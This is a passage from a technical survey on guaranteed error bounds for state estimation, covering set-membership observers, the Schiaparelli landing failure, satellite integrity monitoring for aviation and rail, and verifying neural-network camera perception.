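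Boxes can also grow without any new uncertainty. In suitable units, the state of a weight bouncing on a spring traces a circle in the plane of position and velocity. Suppose an observer starts with a square box and draws a new upright box eight times per bounce. The square turns by 45 degrees in each step, and the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. After one full bounce, every possible state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

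An ellipsoid can slant and rotate, so it avoids both problems. Schweppe published an algorithm for tracking ellipsoids in 1968. In Bertsekas and Rhodes's version, the correction weights do not depend on the readings, so engineers can compute them in advance. But adding a disturbance to an ellipsoid, or cutting it with a measurement, generally produces some other shape, so the observer has to put a new ellipsoid around it each time.

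A zonotope is a set of the form

c + ξ₁g₁ + ξ₂g₂ + … + ξₖgₖ, with every multiplier ξ between −1 and 1.

The point c is the centre, and the vectors g are called generators. The parallelogram above has its centre at zero and the generators (1, 0) and (1, 1). A linear motion transforms the centre and the generators, and adding a disturbance appends its generators to the list. Both operations are exact and take little computation. However, every zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The reading between 1.5 and 2 cuts the parallelogram down to a triangle, which has no such symmetry, so a zonotope can only enclose it loosely.

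Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, solved this by allowing linear equations between the multipliers. In the example, the position is ξ₁ + ξ₂ and the reading is 1.75 + 0.25γ, where γ is another multiplier between −1 and 1. Setting the two equal gives

ξ₁ + ξ₂ − 0.25γ = 1.75,

and the multipliers that satisfy this equation produce exactly the triangle. In general, finding out whether a constrained zonotope is empty requires a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Sometimes the answer is visible at once. If the reading were 2.4 instead of 1.75, the left-hand side could reach at most 2.25, so no state would fit. A small checker can confirm that with one addition, however large the program that found it.

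| Set | Linear motion | Adding a disturbance | Cutting with a measurement | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Usually approximate | Exact | Exact if each sensor measures one quantity | Fixed size |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Approximate | Approximate | Fixed size |
| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | Approximate | Grows with each disturbance |
| Constrained zonotope | Exact | Exact | Exact | Grows with each disturbance and measurement |

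General polytopes, which are shapes with any number of flat faces, also give exact results for all three operations. But Scott and colleagues warn that the usual methods of computing with them become very computationally intensive and numerically unstable above about five dimensions.

The description of a constrained zonotope grows quickly. With two state variables, two disturbance generators and one measurement per step, an observer that starts with two generators has 302 generators and 100 equations after 100 steps. The observer therefore has to replace the set regularly with a simpler, slightly larger one. Holzinger and Althoff allowed at most five equations in their two-dimensional tests.

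The error from these replacements accumulates. *Cutting Corners on Uncertainty* (2026) compared several ways of simplifying zonotopes in a monitor for a wheeled robot, and the approximation error grew over time with all of them. *Predictive Zonotope Reduction* (2026) proposes choosing the method at each step based on how it is likely to affect later simplifications.

Nonlinear motion adds another approximation. A common method evaluates the function at the centre of the set and multiplies the distance from the centre by every slope the function has in the set. For example, the flow out of a water tank depends on the square root of the water level. If the level is between 16 and 24 m, the square root is between 4.00 and 4.90. The method gives 4.47 ± 0.50, or about 3.97 to 4.97, because it uses the steepest slope everywhere. The bounds become much looser near an empty tank, where the slope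 of the square root is very large.

### Interval observers

An interval observer tracks an upper and a lower limit for each quantity with two modified copies of an ordinary observer. Suppose the state changes as ẋ = Ax + w and the measurement is y = Cx + v. The disturbance w lies between w⁻ and w⁺, and V contains the largest possible size of each measurement error. The upper estimate follows

ẋ⁺ = Ax⁺ + L(y − Cx⁺) + w⁺ + |L|V,

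where L is again the correction weight and |L| is L with every minus sign removed. The lower estimate uses w⁻ and subtracts |L|V. Subtracting the true motion from the upper estimate gives an equation for the gap e = x⁺ − x:

ė = (A − LC)e + (w⁺ − w) + (Lv + |L|V).

The last two terms are never negative, and the gap e starts at zero or above. Suppose one component of e reaches zero while the others are still zero or positive. Its diagonal entry in A − LC then contributes nothing, so its rate of change depends only on the off-diagonal entries and the last two terms. If the off-diagonal entries are all zero or positive, the component cannot fall below zero. By the same argument, the lower estimate stays below the true state.

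Control theorists call a matrix with this property "Metzler" or "cooperative". The matrix must also be stable, or the limits could move apart indefinitely. Mazenc and Bernard (2011), in *Interval observers for linear time-invariant systems with disturbances*, credit the underlying theorem to Gouzé, Rapaport and Hadj-Sadok (2000), in *Interval observers for uncertain biological systems*. The 2000 paper used such observers to bound unmeasured quantities in models of an animal population and a water treatment process.

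The condition fails even for estimating a car's speed from its position. With correction weights l₁ and l₂, the matrix A − LC has the rows (−l₁, 1) and (−l₂, 0). Stability requires l₂ to be positive, but then the off-diagonal entry −l₂ is negative.

The usual remedy is to track different quantities. With l₁ = 3 and l₂ = 2, the observer can track z₁ = p − v and z₂ = 2p − v, where p is the position in metres and v the speed in metres per second. In these coordinates the matrix has −1 and −2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so it satisfies both conditions. The observer recovers the position as p = z₂ − z₁. The highest possible position is therefore the upper limit of z₂ minus the lower limit of z₁, which couples the two estimates.

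This conversion loses information. If the position is known to within ±1 m and the speed to within ±1 m/s at the start, z₁ is known to within ±2 and z₂ to within ±3. Converting back immediately gives ±5 m for the position and ±7 m/s for the speed. Without disturbances or noise, these limits shrink to about ±0.11 m and ±0.21 m/s after three seconds.

For systems that oscillate, a suitable fixed change of coordinates may not exist. Mazenc and Bernard use coordinates that rotate at the frequency of the oscillation, and prove that this works for every linear system whose motion decays exponentially. For systems that move in discrete steps, *On Interval Observer Design for Time-Invariant Discrete-Time Systems* (Efimov, Perruquetti and colleagues) gives a design that needs no change of coordinates. *Distributed Adaptive Neural Interval Observers for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026) still requires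 a stable Metzler matrix, and changes coordinates if it cannot get one directly.

Holzinger and Althoff know of no pure interval observer for general nonlinear discrete-time systems. The methods they classify as interval observers compute upper and lower bounds on the state separately, but then intersect the result with the measurements.

### Measured set sizes and run times

Holzinger and Althoff ran 14 observers on the same problems: an oscillator with two state variables, in a nearly linear and a strongly nonlinear form, and chains of 6 and 30 connected water tanks. For one observer of each type, the table gives the computing time per step and the typical side length of the smallest box around its sets, relative to the tightest observer in that test. All results are for 100 steps.

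| Set | Oscillator, nearly linear | Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 6 tanks | 30 tanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 11.7 ms, 1.64 | 12.2 ms, 1.00 | 56.9 ms, 1.00 | 326 ms, 1.00 |
| Ellipsoid | 6.6 ms, 1.00 | Failed | 8.6 ms, 4.12 | Failed |
| Zonotope | 3.3 ms, 3.04 | 3.0 ms, 1.05 | 11.6 ms, 2.12 | 1,256 ms, 4.39 |
| Constrained zonotope | 26.9 ms, 1.12 | 25.0 ms, 1.02 | 94.7 ms, 1.88 | Failed |

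Plain boxes did surprisingly well, given the spring example. This box method divides each box into slices, moves the slices separately and puts a new box around the results, which removes much of the excess. In three of the four tests it also used extra equations linking the state variables. The measure also favours boxes. When compared instead by average width in random directions, the three observers that completed the 30-tank test were within 8% of one another.

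In that test, with sensors on 21 of the 30 tanks, the best observer reduced the uncertainty in each water level from 8 m to a typical 0.31 m. Most of the others failed because their sets kept growing until they included negative water levels, for which the square root is undefined. Two methods would have had to examine all of the roughly one billion corners of a 30-dimensional box.

A controller that runs ten times a second has 100 ms for each step. The constrained zonotope observer takes almost that long with six tanks, and no observer that completed the 30-tank test was fast enough. Holzinger and Althoff ran the tests in MATLAB on a desktop processor and note that optimised code would be faster. They also used compromise settings, so each method could perform better if tuned individually.

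If a robust certificate relies on the observer's set, the observer becomes part of the trusted base, because a bug that makes the set too small can let a dangerous command through. Software for these methods is publicly available, including the MATLAB library in *ZETA* (2025), but that does not mean it has been verified. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) is a step toward machine-checked sets. It encodes zonotope predictions in differential dynamic logic, the logic that ModelPlex uses, and then formally verifies a control envelope, which is a rule for the commands a controller may issue. This covers the observer's prediction step, but intersecting the predicted set with measurements would need a separate proof.

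### Where the noise bounds come from

Every guarantee so far assumes that the bounds on noise and disturbance are correct. Engineers get these bounds from data sheets, calibration tests and reasoning about physical limits, such as the maximum acceleration of a loaded lorry.

Tests can't prove an error bound, though a single larger error disproves it. Suppose engineers compare an hour's worth of readings, 36,000 of them, with a more accurate instrument and find no error above 0.5 m. If the readings are independent, this shows with 95% confidence that fewer than about one reading in 12,000 has an error above the bound, which would still allow about three violations an hour. The result also applies only to the test conditions, which may not have included fog, a hot sensor or an attacker.

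For some kinds of noise, no finite bound always holds. If the errors follow a bell curve, a bound of five standard deviations fails about once in 1.7 million readings, or once every two days at ten readings a second. Learning the model from data still requires assuming a noise bound. *Data-Driven Set-Based Estimation using Matrix Zonotopes with Set Containment Guarantees* replaces the designer's model with the set of all models that fit recorded data, but uses noise bounds to determine which models fit.

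A very wide error bound can hide a sensor fault and still fail to keep the true state in the set. Suppose the error limit in the lorry example is 1 m instead of 0.5 m. After the first reading, the set is [1.5, 3.1], and the next prediction is [2.4, 4.2]. The reading of 5.0 m now allows [4.0, 6.0], which overlaps the prediction, so it no longer raises an alarm. The false reading of 4.4 m leaves [3.4, 4.2], which still excludes the lorry's true position of 3.05 m.

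### Schiaparelli

Schiaparelli, a test lander built for the European Space Agency (ESA), entered Mars's atmosphere on 19 October 2016. It calculated its orientation by adding up the rotation rates from its inertial sensor. It calculated its height from the distance to the ground that its radar measured along the lander's axis, correcting for the angle between that axis and the vertical.

According to *ExoMars 2016*, the public version of the inquiry report (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the Schiaparelli lander's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander swung faster than its inertial sensor could measure. The sensor flagged that it had reached its limit. While the flag was up, the software assumed that the lander was turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, but it was swinging back and forth. The flag stayed up for about one second, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli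 landing investigation makes progress*. By then the estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software treated the lander as almost upside down.

The engineers had believed the flag would last only 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it. At the same rate, 15 milliseconds would have caused an error of about 2.5 degrees, and Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded.

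The swinging soon died down, and the radar then worked correctly. But height is distance multiplied by the cosine of the angle from the vertical, and the cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97. At a true height of 3.7 km, this gives a calculated height of about −3.6 km.

The software compared the radar with the inertial measurements, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. A time-out rule then accepted the radar data anyway, because the lander could not land without it. The designers had expected any disagreement to come from a radar fault, so the software did not check the orientation estimate. The software released the parachute and fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30. The thruster shutoff rule added the energy of height and speed, and the large negative height estimate outweighed the speed. Schiaparelli fell from 3.7 km and hit the ground at about 150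 m/s.

A sensor at its limit shows only that the true rate is at least that high. Given only this lower bound, a set-membership observer would have enlarged its set of possible orientations, perhaps until it covered every angle. The radar could then have narrowed the set, since an echo from the ground rules out orientations with the antennas facing the sky. The inquiry board believed that the onboard equipment could potentially have achieved a landing even after the orientation error.

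The expected rotation rates came from Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs. Some runs produced rates above 150 degrees a second, but the engineers did not leave enough margin. Their parachute model also omitted the rapid changes in the canopy's area at supersonic speed, so more runs of the same model would not have revealed them. The board found that these changes alone could explain the swinging. When NASA later simulated the descent with a more detailed model, many runs exceeded the sensor's limit.

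Tolker-Nielsen recommends simple plausibility checks, for example that height is never negative and cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. The lander would also need backup modes for when a check fails.

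## Error limits with a stated risk in aviation and rail

Some kinds of noise have no finite bound, so engineers in aviation and rail state an error limit together with the probability that the true error exceeds it. Aircraft and trains use position estimates with such limits every day.

### Protection levels and alert limits

An aircraft descending toward a runway in cloud can follow a path computed from satellite signals, such as those of GPS. Whether it may do so depends on four quantities:

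- The alert limit is the largest position error that the operation can tolerate. Designers fix it in advance for each type of approach.
- The protection level is the error bound that the receiver computes for its current position.
- The integrity risk is the probability that the true error exceeds its stated limit without a timely warning.
- The time to alert is the longest delay allowed before that warning.

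The aircraft may fly the approach only while the protection level is below the alert limit. This splits the work of a robust certificate between the designers and the receiver. The designers establish beforehand that the approach is safe for every position within the alert limit of the estimate, so the receiver only has to establish that the true position is within that limit.

For APV-I, a type of approach with vertical guidance, ESA lists alert limits of 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically, a time to alert of 10 seconds, and an integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. At 70 m/s on a three-degree slope, an aircraft covers 700 m and descends 37 m in the 10 seconds allowed for the warning.

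### How a receiver checks its satellites

A receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the signal's travel time. Its clock is inaccurate, and an error of one microsecond changes every calculated distance by 300 m. The receiver therefore needs four satellites to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the clock error.

Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses extra satellites to check for faulty measurements. According to *Analysis of a HAPS-Aided GNSS in Urban Areas using a RAIM Algorithm* (2023), a receiver needs at least five satellites to detect a faulty measurement and six to exclude it. If five measurements are inconsistent, the receiver can tell that something is wrong, but removing any one leaves four with no spare measurement to check them against, so it can't identify the faulty one. A sixth satellite makes this possible because the five measurements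 that remain after removing the faulty one are consistent.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that each of six satellites gives a direct reading of the aircraft's height, and the receiver averages the six readings. The random errors in the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 m. A fault then makes one reading 120 m too high, which raises the average by 20 m. The receiver recalculates the average six times, leaving out a different satellite each time.

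| Satellite left out | Error of the remaining average | Difference from the full average |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty one | 0 m | 20 m |
| Any other | 24 m | 4 m |

*Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* (2024) sets an alarm threshold for each difference, based on the acceptable probability of a false alarm. Apart from an allowance for bias, the threshold is

T = K × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the difference when nothing is faulty, and K is the number of standard deviations that chance alone exceeds with the permitted probability. In the example, σ is 3.65 m. If the six comparisons together may cause a false alarm once in 100,000 times, K is 4.79 and the threshold is 17.5 m. The difference of 20 m exceeds it, so the receiver excludes the faulty satellite.

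A fault of 90 m would have produced a difference of only 15 m and no alarm. The protection level has to cover such cases, and *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes it as the largest error that the test is not expected to detect. *Jackknife ARAIM* (2025) calculates it by listing the possible faults, including no fault at all, and giving each an equal share of the permitted integrity risk. For each fault, the protection level PL must satisfy

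P(error above PL without an alarm, given the fault) × P(fault) ≤ share of the risk.

The example has seven cases, one with no fault and one for a fault in each of the six satellites. If the whole risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ is available for height and is split equally, each case gets about 2.9 × 10⁻⁸.

With no fault, the average of six readings has a standard deviation of 8.2 m. Random error alone exceeds 5.55 standard deviations with the permitted probability, so the protection level (PL) must be at least 45 m.

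Suppose a satellite is faulty with probability 10⁻⁵. The error of the full average is at most the error of the five good readings' average plus the difference between the two averages. That difference is at most 17.5 m, because a larger one would trigger an alarm. Because the fault is so rare, the bound on the error of the five good readings' average may fail in 0.29% of such cases, which corresponds to 2.98 standard deviations, or 27 m. The total error bound is 44 m.

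The protection level is the larger result, 45 m, which is below the 50 m alert limit. But once the receiver has excluded a satellite, the same calculation with the remaining five gives 50.6 m, so the aircraft has to abandon the approach even though the measurements from those five are consistent.

### What the protection level assumes

The calculation used a fault probability of 10⁻⁵. An aviation rule text, *M.C. for Am. to CAR ANS Part 6 ICAO Annex 10* (2019), allows any satellite a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ per hour of a large GPS range error with no alert within ten seconds. With about 30 satellites in orbit, that permits two or three such faults a year. If the true probability in the example were 10⁻⁴, the receiver would still compute a protection level of 45 m, but the intended risk would require about 50 m.

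The standard deviation and the shape of the error curve are assumptions too. Engineers base them on long records of satellite errors, but confirming a risk of one in five million with 95% confidence would take 15 million approaches without a failure, so they have to extrapolate. A bell curve may underestimate how often very large errors occur. *Jackknife ARAIM* is designed for errors that do not follow a bell curve.

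The assumption that satellites fail independently matters even more. If they do, each with probability 10⁻⁵, the chance of a double fault among the 15 possible pairs is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, less than 1% of the permitted risk. A designer can subtract that amount from the permitted risk and not test for double faults. But if a single cause could disturb two satellites with probability 10⁻⁶, that alone would be five times the permitted risk.

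Early RAIM methods generally assumed at most one faulty measurement. Newer ones account for some common-cause failures. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) tests for faults in single satellites, in whole constellations such as GPS, and in any two of these together. A constellation-wide fault might come from wrong clock or orbit data.

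A coordinated counterfeit of all the satellite signals can still pass the check. Suppose all six height readings are 200 m too high. The full average and every average of five are then also 200 m too high. They differ from each other only because of random errors, as in normal operation, so the receiver raises no alarm. The protection level stays at 45 m because the receiver calculates it from the number of satellites and the assumed errors, not from the readings. To deceive a real receiver, the counterfeiter would choose a false position and give each imitated signal the delay it would have there. The receiver cannot test for this by leaving out every satellite, because it would then have no signals from which to calculate a position for comparison.

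Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* examines a related attack, in which a spoofer sends counterfeit correction messages. The spoofer can choose the size and sign of each satellite's error so that all the errors push the position in the same direction. In the height example, a 60 m error in one satellite moves the average by 10 m, while the same error in all six moves it by 60 m.

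### Trains and track beacons

A train equipped with the European Train Control System (ETCS) measures its position from balises, which are passive transponders mounted on the track that transmit data when a train passes over them. Between balises, an odometer measures the distance travelled, typically from wheel rotation.

The odometer's error accumulates with distance, so ETCS surrounds the estimated position of the train's front with a confidence interval that widens as the train travels. UNISIG's *Performance Requirements for Interoperability* (2023), a specification from a group of signalling manufacturers, permits an error of

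±(5 m + 5% of the measured distance).

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026) keeps this version of the specification mandatory.

| Measured distance since the balise | Permitted error | Interval for the train's front |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | ±5 m | −5 to 5 m |
| 500 m | ±30 m | 470 to 530 m |
| 1,000 m | ±55 m | 945 to 1,055 m |
| 2,000 m | ±105 m | 1,895 to 2,105 m |

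The EU railway agency's *Glossary of Terms and Abbreviations* (ERA, 2023) calls the two ends the minimum and maximum safe front end. Its definitions also add the uncertainty in the balise's location. If that uncertainty is 5 m, the interval at 1,000 m runs from 940 to 1,060 m.

The permitted error is a performance requirement, and the true error can be larger. When a train brakes on slippery rails, several wheels may slide at once, so sensors on different axles all measure too short a distance. This common-cause failure is dangerous because the train is further along than the odometer indicates. UNISIG therefore requires the equipment to calculate a safe interval even during a malfunction, but leaves each supplier to propose how to demonstrate the odometer's accuracy.

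To stop a train before a given point, ETCS has to assume the train is as far forward as the interval allows. It also accounts for errors in the measured speed. UNISIG permits ±2 km/h at low speeds, rising to ±12 km/h at 500 km/h, which gives about ±4.8 km/h at 160 km/h.

Suppose a train is estimated to be 1,000 m past a balise and travelling at 160 km/h. It must stop before the 2,200 m point and can brake at 1 m/s². By these estimates, it has 1,200 m left and needs 988 m to stop, leaving 212 m to spare. In the worst case, ignoring the balise's own uncertainty, its front is at 1,055 m and its speed is 164.8 km/h. It then has 1,145 m left and needs 1,047 m, leaving only 98 m. ERA's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains that the computer must also allow for the time the brakes take to reach full force. A two-second delay would use up 92 m of the remaining distance, so ETCS would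 have to command the emergency brake almost immediately.

ETCS treats a train as having run past the end of its permitted route only when the train's minimum safe front end has passed that point, and must then command the emergency brake within one second. Using the maximum end of the interval instead would trigger the brake on trains that had stopped correctly.

ERA gives a tolerable hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour for the on-board equipment, or one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years of operation. The rate covers failures to command the brakes when the information given to ETCS requires it, but not the brakes themselves. ERA notes that engineers can model the variation in braking on dry rails fairly easily, but braking on wet rails remains extremely difficult to model.

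### Resetting the interval

When the train reaches the next balise, the interval shrinks again. This reset depends on knowing the distance between balises. ETCS can supply that distance through "linking", which announces the next balise group in advance. If the train does not detect the group within an expected window, the equipment takes a specified action.

Without linking data, a reset can narrow the position interval so much that it no longer contains the train's true position. *Partial Implementation of CR782 in Switzerland* (Wilhelm, 2019) describes a rule under which the train assumes it has travelled exactly the estimated distance. Suppose the odometer has measured 1,000 m between two balises when the true distance is 1,040 m, and the train has to stop 2,200 m after the first. At the second balise, ETCS calculates 1,200 m remaining, but the true distance is 1,160 m. The old interval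 of ±55 m contained the true position. A new interval of ±15 m would not, and the train may brake 25 m too late.

An error in the other direction makes the train brake too early. Wilhelm reports that this happened several times in trials of equipment that fully followed the rule. Switzerland told suppliers not to implement the relevant parts. In one alternative, each instruction that depends on a location, such as a speed restriction, keeps its own interval until the train no longer needs it.

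### Satellite positioning for trains

Satellite positioning could reduce the number of balises and allow trains to run closer together. *Operational requirements and system capabilities of an ASTP system* (2025), from the EU research partnership Europe's Rail, proposes a system that gives a train's absolute position at all times. Instead of growing until the next balise, the position's confidence interval would have to stay within one of two limits, depending on whether the train is in an area with operating constraints. The paper leaves it to later demonstrations to confirm that the required performance is achievable.

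The companion document, *System requirements of ASTP system* (El Fassi and Gharios, 2025), requires the equipment to withhold any value that it cannot calculate within the tolerable hazard rate. The equipment might still report the train's speed when it cannot determine the train's position. If a fault in its safety processes means it can no longer guarantee safe operation, it must send nothing.

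Integrity is harder to demonstrate for trains than for aircraft. An aircraft on approach usually has a clear view of the sky, but trains run beside buildings and through cuttings. A wall can reflect signals from several satellites at once, making the measured distances to all of them too long. Such errors are neither rare nor independent, and the satellites' own fault rate does not include them.

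The required rates also differ. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per aircraft approach corresponds to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour if an approach takes 150 seconds. The magazine Coordinates gives a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for a balise group, thousands of times lower. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a missed warning does not always lead to an accident, but a satellite system approved for aircraft would still need further safeguards to replace a balise.

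Coordinates also reports a reliability problem with EGNOS, the European system that broadcasts GPS corrections and warnings. Using GPS alone, it could not meet the ETCS requirement of 300,000 hours between on-board failures in difficult operating conditions. The proposed remedy was a second channel using Galileo, Europe's satellite constellation. A second channel would help when one fails, but a reflection or a jammer near the track could affect both.

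CLUG2's *Project Structure* describes calculating safe confidence intervals from satellite data, a track map, and measurements from a test train in Switzerland. Kazim (2026), in *GNSS Jamming Detection with Automatic Gain Control (AGC) and Carrier-to-Noise Ratio Density*, uses an off-the-shelf receiver to look for jamming, based on how much the receiver amplifies its input and how strong each satellite signal is relative to noise. Jamming drowns out the real signals, so it is more likely to leave a train without a position than to give it a false one chosen by an attacker.

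El Fassi and Gharios list several unresolved questions, including whether the sensors are ready to deliver the required performance within the safety targets. They warn against using the requirements on their own for an industrial ETCS project until the rail sector has agreed on the answers.

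## Bounding the errors of cameras read by neural networks

A satellite receiver works out its position from signal travel times with a known formula, so engineers can calculate how an error in the times affects the position. Nobody has a comparable formula for a camera's pixel values, because a picture of a road depends on the sun, the rain, the wear on the paint and the dirt on the lens as well as on where the car is. A neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, then uses those pixels to estimate quantities such as the car's distance from the middle of its lane.

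To prove that a network estimates lane position to within 20 cm, engineers would first have to define the set of all pictures of a lane, with the correct lane position for each. *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody can formally prove a network accurate in this sense, because no specification states which images correspond to which true state. *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) cites as obstacles the complex ways light and weather affect images and the lack of meaningful specifications for networks. Researchers have instead tried to get error bounds from labelled data, the needs of the controller, a model of the camera, or statistics on past errors.

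### Smoothness between labelled examples

Dean and colleagues, whose robust safety filter needs an error bound as an input, proposed getting one from the training data. Engineers collect images and label each with the state in which the camera took it. If the right answer changes smoothly from one image to the next, the error in a new state can't be much larger than the errors in labelled states nearby. Their bound is

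‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√n.

Here n is the number of training examples whose states lie within a distance γ of the state x. L limits how quickly the error can grow with distance from those examples, and σ reflects the noise in the labels. With L = 0.1, γ = 2 m, σ = 1 m and 25 examples, the bound is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 m. With 100 examples it falls to 0.3 m, but adding more examples within the same 2 m cannot bring it below 0.2 m. Engineers therefore need to collect more examples around states where the safety condition allows less error.

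The bound's weak point is L, which describes images that nobody has collected. The argument also treats the image as a function of the state alone, so it assumes that a car in a given position always produces the same picture, which is false if a cloud passes. Dean and colleagues derive the bound for a simple kind of regression and offer it only as a simplified model of how a neural network's errors depend on its data.

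A test of the idea on a simulated Segway used 800 labelled images from a virtual camera to estimate its position and tilt. The robust filter assumed an error of at most 0.2 and kept the Segway safe, while an ordinary filter did not. The largest error during the robust run was 0.201, so the premise about the state estimate was slightly false, but the filter's spare margin covered the difference.

### Perception contracts

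Engineers can also start from the controller and work out how accurate the network needs to be. A perception contract, as Astorga and colleagues define it, is a set of pairs, each with a true state and an estimate. For every pair, a controller that acts on the estimate keeps the system within its safety condition. Formal tools can prove that the whole system is safe if the network's estimates always satisfy the contract, and engineers then have to test whether they do. The contract allows different errors in different states because, for example, a car in the middle of its lane can tolerate a larger error than one near the edge and pointing outward.

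Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, applied a version of this to LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in colour images of 512 × 256 pixels. They simulated an electric car up to 1.2 m from the lane's centre and up to 15 degrees off its direction, and divided these states into a grid of 40 to 160 cells. For each cell, they fitted a formula for LaneNet's typical estimate and computed how far an estimate could deviate from it before the controller would let the car's tracking error grow.

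Finally, they rendered at least 300 images per cell and counted how many estimates stayed within that distance. With 300 images, the true fraction is at most 0.062 below the measured one, with 90% confidence, so even if all 300 pass, up to 6.2% of such images could fail. At ten images a second, that would allow a bad estimate every 1.6 seconds on average. Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading the fraction as a probability that the system is safe, because images on real roads may occur in different proportions.

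Astorga and colleagues' method did worst near the middle of the lane, where the car was safest. A car at the centre can only move away from it, so the rule that tracking error must not grow allowed almost no error in the estimate. They therefore relaxed the rule for cars close to the centre. Using 24,144 simulated images in 40 regions, their program found a suitable contract in about 85% of attempts, and in every region under one of the relaxed settings.

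The contracts were then checked against 800 new simulated drives. They correctly sorted 99.9% of the new estimates into safe and unsafe in regions where all the training images had led to safe behaviour, and between 80% and 89% in regions where some had led to unsafe behaviour. So the contracts were least reliable in the regions where the network was also least reliable. The training images also covered only day and dawn.

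A car on the road can't check such a contract, because that requires the true state. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Perception Contracts and Applications*, therefore trained a model to surround each estimate with a set that contains the true value with high probability, and applied it to a quadcopter's vision system. A robust certificate needs such a set, but this one is learned from data and can fail to contain the true value.

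### Proofs that include a model of the camera

If engineers add a model of the camera to the proof, they can treat the camera and the network as one function from states to estimates. The simplest model is geometric. A camera with a focal length of 800 pixels shows a lane marking 1.8 m to the side and 20 m ahead at 800 × 1.8/20 = 72 pixels from the centre of the image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) uses a geometric model of this general kind. Such a model predicts where a painted line appears in the image, but not how shadows, skid marks or glare change the pixels around it.

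The standard test case for learned camera models is TaxiNet, a neural network that uses images from a camera on an aircraft's wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the runway's centreline. A simple rule then steers the aircraft back toward the line. Boeing supplied the network for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) and required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. That study searched for failures using images from X-Plane, a flight simulator, but such a search can't prove that there are none.

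Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, aimed for a proof. They took 10,000 X-Plane images from a 200 m stretch of one runway and shrank each to 8 × 16 grey pixels. They then trained a generator, a network that produces an image from a position, a heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers represent variation between images taken in the same state, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. Joining the generator to TaxiNet gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, small enough for existing verification tools.

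The analysis divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering command in each, and traced which cells the aircraft could reach next. If the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline. The results were inconclusive for some states in which the aircraft is near the runway's edge and pointing outward, where it probably has too little room to turn.

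The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To see how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each of the generator's training images to the nearest image it can produce. The distances were mostly small but not zero, so the proof doesn't strictly cover even the simulated images in the training set.

*SAVER* (2024), which tests networks by random sampling, describes a TaxiNet aircraft that starts 5 m off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. With random noise added to every pixel, the aircraft's likelihood of being within 1 m of the line after 100 m of taxiing was below 90%. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) includes the network's mistakes in its model by treating TaxiNet as one random step in a Markov chain, which assigns probabilities to moves between a finite number of states.

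The strongest recent result of this kind concerns emergency braking. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) examines a simulated car that approaches a stationary obstacle and estimates the distance from 32 × 32 pixel images 20 times a second. The paper divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

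| Images | Cells proved safe | Cells with a failure | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, existing generator | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new camera model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The earlier method, from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), left 38% of the grey version undecided. Almost all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. The high number of failures is partly due to the simulated car's limited braking. It can slow by at most 7.9 m/s², so it could not stop in time from about 32% of the starting states even with perfect distance readings.

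The new camera model is also easier to interpret because its extra inputs represent physical conditions, such as lighting. Each input has a stated range, so engineers can tell which conditions the proof covers. The existing generator's extra inputs are random numbers with no direct physical meaning.

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the benchmark's original network with a simpler one. The original uses attention, a mechanism that relates distant parts of an image to one another, and verifiers currently handle it poorly. The original was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 m against 0.38 m, but in about ten GPU-hours they could prove only 10 cells safe with it, compared with 120 for the simpler network.

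This matters for vision-language models and robot foundation models, which turn images and instructions into text or movements. They rely heavily on attention and often have billions of parameters, compared with 1.7 million in the original braking network. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that these systems also share image encoders, so a weakness in one encoder carries over to every system built on it.

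### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction treats the network as a black box, so it works for a model of any size. It takes a list of past errors and produces a bound for the next one.

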